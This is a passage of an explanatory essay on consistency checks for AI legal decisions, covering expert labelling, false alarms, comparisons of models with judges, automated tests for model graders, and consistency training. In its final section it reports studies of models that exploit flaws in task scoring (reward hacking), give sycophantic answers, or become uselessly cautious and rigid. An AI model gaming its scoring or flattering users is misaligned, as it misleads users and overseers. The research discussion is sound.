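All these rates depend on the labels. Before using a check, the evaluator should draw a random sample of pairs and ask at least two experts to label each pair as required, forbidden or permitted. The experts should work separately, without seeing the evaluator's labels or any model's answers, since a fluent answer could influence them.

The share of pairs on which the experts agree can be misleading when one label is much more common than the others. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement that chance alone would produce, then

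κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Suppose two lawyers sort pairs into "forbidden" and "not forbidden" and agree on 90% of them. If each calls 80% of the pairs forbidden, chance would produce 68% agreement, and κ is 0.69. If each calls 95% forbidden, chance would produce 90.5% agreement, and κ is slightly below zero. In the second case, the lawyers never both call the same pair "not forbidden".

The evaluator should then find out why the experts disagree. If the prompt leaves out a premise, the evaluator can add it. If one expert misread the facts, the evaluator can correct the label. If the experts read the law differently and both readings are defensible, the right label is "permitted". Demir and Canbaz's study of citations suggests that such cases may be common.

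After running the check, the evaluator estimates the share of false alarms by giving experts a random sample of the violations, mixed with pairs that passed, without telling them which are which. If the experts find a proper ground for change in 10 of the 40 apparent unwarranted reversals, the estimated share of false alarms is 25%, with an interval from 14% to 40%. The pairs that passed need review too, because the evaluator may have overlooked information that should have changed the AI's conclusion.

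The evaluator should do this for each invariant separately. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* found that some relations had a high failure rate and few false alarms. An invariant that works for one task can be wrong for another. The study's catalogue of 191 published relations includes one under which changing the tense should alter the answer to a question, and another under which it should leave a text's sentiment the same.

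### Running the check on human decisions

An evaluator can test any invariant on people in the same way as the ordering of criminal records, but the result can depend on who takes part.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o an experiment already run on 31 US federal judges. It simulated an appeal in a war crimes case and varied how sympathetically the file portrayed the defendant and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not. Law students had responded the same way, but the judges had shown the opposite pattern. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges, but none worked.

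Suppose an evaluator used these cases to test a check that forbids a change of outcome when only the sympathetic details change. The students' decisions would support the check, and the judges' would count against it. The judges may have let an irrelevant fact sway them, or they may have thought the law left them some discretion. The evaluator can ask the judges for their reasons, and relabel the change as permitted only if other lawyers agree that those reasons have a basis in law.

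Sometimes the people are wrong. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, which reports on an April 2026 lecture by Posner, describes another experiment, on which jurisdiction's law should govern a dispute. Human judges reached inconsistent outcomes and occasionally made factual or legal errors, while AI models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes. Posner suggested that this strictness may also be a weakness, and asked the audience whether they would want law students to be judges.

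Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar rigidity in about 50,000 decisions across six experiments. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded legal rules when told to decide by justice, whereas people balanced the two. The models' decisions also varied much less than people's. Precedents had little effect on the models, which seems at odds with GPT-4o's response to precedent in the war crimes case. But the experiments used precedent differently, since Posner and Saran varied whether the decision under appeal agreed with it. All these models are now old, and newer ones may balance law and justice differently.

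Judges also differ from one another. Zambrano (2025), in *The Judge Variable*, studied 18,937 French appeal rulings on where children should live after their parents separate, a question on which the law lists considerations without ranking them. Programs trained on one judge's past rulings predicted that judge's decisions with F₁ scores of up to 92.85%. A program trained on many judges' rulings scored 82.63%, despite having 20 to 100 times as much data. This suggests that judges have stable habits of their own, but the evidence is indirect because the judges decided different cases. For example, children went to live with their mothers in 74% of the rulings from Montpellier and 59% of those from Bourges, but the families may have differed as well as the judges.

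Zambrano says it is impractical to give several judges the same case file, because judges tend to take offence. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* did this with 123 retired judges, who passed sentence in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. Sentences from GPT, Gemini and Claude varied significantly less than the judges' did. This comparison favours the models, since 123 people with separate careers have more reason to differ than three families of models. It also measures disagreement between judges, not whether each judge treats related cases consistently.

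### Strict checks, looser checks and the worst violations

A strict check covers only pairs whose label is beyond serious dispute, such as two orderings of the same dated facts. A looser one covers more situations, for example by forbidding a change whenever the new fact concerns the defendant's character. The looser check finds more errors, but it also raises false alarms in cases where character matters. Here are invented results for one model:

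| | Strict check | Looser check |
|---|---|---|
| Violations reported | 10 | 80 |
| Real errors | 9 | 40 |
| False alarms | 1 | 40 |

If an expert needs 15 minutes to review each violation, reviewing the looser check's results takes 20 hours and finds 31 more errors than the strict check. That may be worthwhile before a court starts using the model. But if software turns violations directly into a published score or a training signal, nobody will catch the 40 false alarms, so the strict check is the better choice. An evaluator can also use the looser check to discover errors, then write strict checks for the kinds of error that experts confirm.

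Evaluators often look for the worst violations, either by sorting the results or by having software search for inputs that break the invariant. This also tends to collect badly specified checks. Let b be the share of checks that are wrong, r the rate at which the model breaks the wrong ones, and e the rate at which it breaks the sound ones. The share of violations that are false alarms is

br / (br + (1 − b)e).

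Suppose 2% of the 800 pairs labelled "forbidden", or 16 pairs, contain a defeater that nobody noticed. A model that revises correctly 75% of the time will reverse on 12 of them. If it makes 40 reversals in all, 30% are false alarms, although only 2% of the labels are wrong. For a better model, which reverses on 95% of the mislabelled pairs and 0.5% of the correctly labelled ones, the share of false alarms rises to about 80%.

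Sorting violations by severity makes this worse. A real defeater can move a competent model from near certainty to near certainty of the opposite, while many of the model's errors will be smaller shifts on close questions. An evaluator who hasn't yet read the cases should therefore be least confident that the largest violations are errors.

*Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) describes an example from ordinary software. Fuzzing tests a program by feeding it large numbers of generated inputs until something fails. One automatically written test assumed that adding spaces to the end of a YAML file never changes its content. This is false for certain blocks of text with no final line break, so the test raised false alarms. The researchers had ChatGPT repair the test, which removed the false alarms that matched the examples ChatGPT had seen, but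 others remained.

An evaluator who finds a bad check should look for the same flaw in every pair, including those the model passed, because removing only the pairs it failed would inflate the model's score. Evaluators should calculate published error rates from a random sample and report the results of any search for the worst cases separately.

### Automated tests for AI judges

Developers increasingly use language models as judges to grade the output of other models. These graders need consistency checks too, and software can now write them. In *SANE*, Ludwick and Hsiao (2026) built a system that reads a grader's description, works out what the grader should be able to detect, and writes suitable tests. They compared it with the Judge Reliability Harness (JRH), an earlier tool that applies a fixed set of tests to every grader.

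A fixed set of checks can be wrong for a particular grader. Adding relevant detail to a summary should lower its score for concision but may raise its score for coverage. For a toxicity grader, SANE added a belittling remark with no swearing to a neutral passage about a neighbourhood energy programme. The toxicity score should not fall by more than a small allowance for randomness.

Ludwick and Hsiao call a test case valid only if it meets three conditions. The rule behind it must fit what the grader is supposed to measure (A), the edited text must make the change that the rule describes (Z), and the expected relation must hold for that particular text (I). The share of valid cases is therefore

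P(A) × P(Z | A) × P(I | A and Z).

| Tool | Rule fits the grader | Text makes the change | Expected relation holds | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANE | 81.2% | 70.8% | 98.7% | 56.8% |
| JRH | 71.4% | 86.0% | 98.6% | 60.6% |

About four in ten of the cases generated by each tool were invalid, so evaluators should validate such tests before using them. SANE's main weakness was carrying out its own edits. In legal reasoning, the third condition would probably fail more often, because even an edit that makes exactly the intended change can matter legally when combined with another fact in the file.

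Ludwick and Hsiao grouped the cases by rule and kept a group if most of the ten cases they sampled from it were valid. SANE produced 77 such groups, 31 of which exposed at least one fault in a grader. JRH produced 21, of which 10 did. SANE found faults in graders of all five qualities tested, while JRH found none in the graders of professionalism and toxicity. SANE's tests for faithfulness, which measures whether a summary sticks to its source, ranked 11 models in much the same order as a benchmark with human labels, with a rank correlation of 0.85 compared with 0.10 for JRH.

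The ranking is good evidence that the tests measure something useful, at least for faithfulness. The counts of faults are less reliable, partly because three runs of GPT-5.2, rather than people, decided which cases were valid, and runs of one model may make the same mistakes. The researchers also ran each grader only once per text, and one violation was enough to count a group as having found a fault. If a sound grader broke each relation by chance 5% of the time, a group of ten cases would have about a 40% chance of wrongly reporting a fault.

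### Training models to be consistent

Developers can also use consistency checks to train models. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that they should make consistency a general training goal. They give each set of related answers a score φ, which is 0 if the answers satisfy the invariant and −1 if they don't. Training then maximises

ordinary training objective + λ × average φ,

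where λ sets how much consistency counts. Pres and colleagues argue that developers will often find it easier to say how two answers should be related than to supply the right answers. The invariant can require a change as well as forbid one, so nothing in the method itself rules out proper revision. They acknowledge that a model could avoid contradictions by becoming uselessly cautious, and that nobody yet knows when such training improves robustness and when it causes "harmful rigidity".

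Training a model to satisfy an invariant can work well when the invariant is sound. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trained harmful-content detectors to give paraphrases of the same text the same verdict. The detectors became more accurate, and the gap between their confidence and their accuracy shrank by up to 40%.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, used the method against sycophancy. They recorded a model's answer to a plain question, then trained the model to give the same answer when the user also expressed a preference for a wrong option. A second version trained the model's internal activity to match instead of its words. Both made Gemini 2.5 Flash and several smaller models less sycophantic, and the version that matched words did not reduce their scores on a test of general knowledge. But the user in the sycophancy test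 always suggested a wrong answer, so the test doesn't show whether the models still responded to good evidence from users.

This kind of training also copies whatever the model already does. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, applied seven consistency methods to models they had deliberately given various faults. The table shows how much the fault's frequency changed, on average, under the two methods that Irpan and colleagues used.

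| Fault | Matching words | Matching internal activity |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in a task's scoring | −48.5 points | −55.2 points |
| Broad misbehaviour after narrow training | −17.5 points | −17.2 points |
| Sycophancy | +10.0 points | +18.8 points |

The 10-point rise could be due to chance, but across all seven methods only 25% of 174 runs reduced sycophancy. Africa and Mani say their result differs from that of Irpan and colleagues because their own models were already sycophantic on the plain prompts, so the training reinforced that behaviour. Among Llama models, sycophancy rose in versions without instruction training but barely rose in versions with it.

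Training on a wrong invariant would teach a good model to ignore relevant facts. Suppose a developer trains the model on the 1,000 pairs and always uses its first answer as the target for the second input. Pairs with matching answers already meet the target, so training would mostly act on the 190 reversals, of which 150 were correct. If the training succeeded completely, inconsistency would fall from 19% to zero and unwarranted reversals from 5% to zero, but missed revisions would rise from 25% to 100%.

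That outcome follows from the arithmetic, but none of these experiments tested it. The closest evidence comes from Ma and colleagues, who trained small models to resist mere insistence. Although that goal is sound, justified updating dropped in three of the four models, each time on three of the four datasets. The drop was not universal. On questions about obscure people and places, the same training cut Llama 3.1's yielding by 41.9 points and raised its updating from reference notes by 9.6 points. Training for both resistance and justified updating reduced the conflict but did not remove it. This was preference training with known answers, so consistency training might behave differently.

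*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports a similar side effect. After training against sycophancy, models accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of simulated users' correct suggestions when the models' first answers were wrong. But the users offered no evidence and said they were unsure, so some of these refusals may have been reasonable.

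Models can also overlook small but important changes without such training. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) tested six models on programming tasks and found that fewer than half adapted when an edit reversed a condition or changed a unit. Training them to treat small edits as irrelevant could make this worse.

Researchers could directly measure how much harm the wrong invariant does by training two copies of a model. They would train one to keep its answer after every added fact. They would train the other to keep its answer only when experts had confirmed that the fact was irrelevant, and to give the correct new answer when the fact was a defeater. They would then compare how often each copy fails to revise its answer when it should on new cases.
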